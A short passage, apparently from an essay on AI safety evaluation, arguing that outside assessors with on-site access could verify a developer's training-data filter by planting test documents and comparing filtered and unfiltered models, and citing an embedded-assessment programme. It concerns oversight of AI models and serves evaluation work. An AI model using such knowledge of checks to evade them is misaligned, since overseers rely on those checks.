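Outsiders could check a filter without the developer publishing its data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. Assessors with similar access could search the training data, plant test documents and compare filtered and unfiltered models, then publish the error rates but not the hazardous material. Without such a check, a cautious reviewer can ignore the filter and still give the developer credit for a failed elicitation test. In the worked example, the reviewer would start from 0.20 and end at 0.70, not 0.91.
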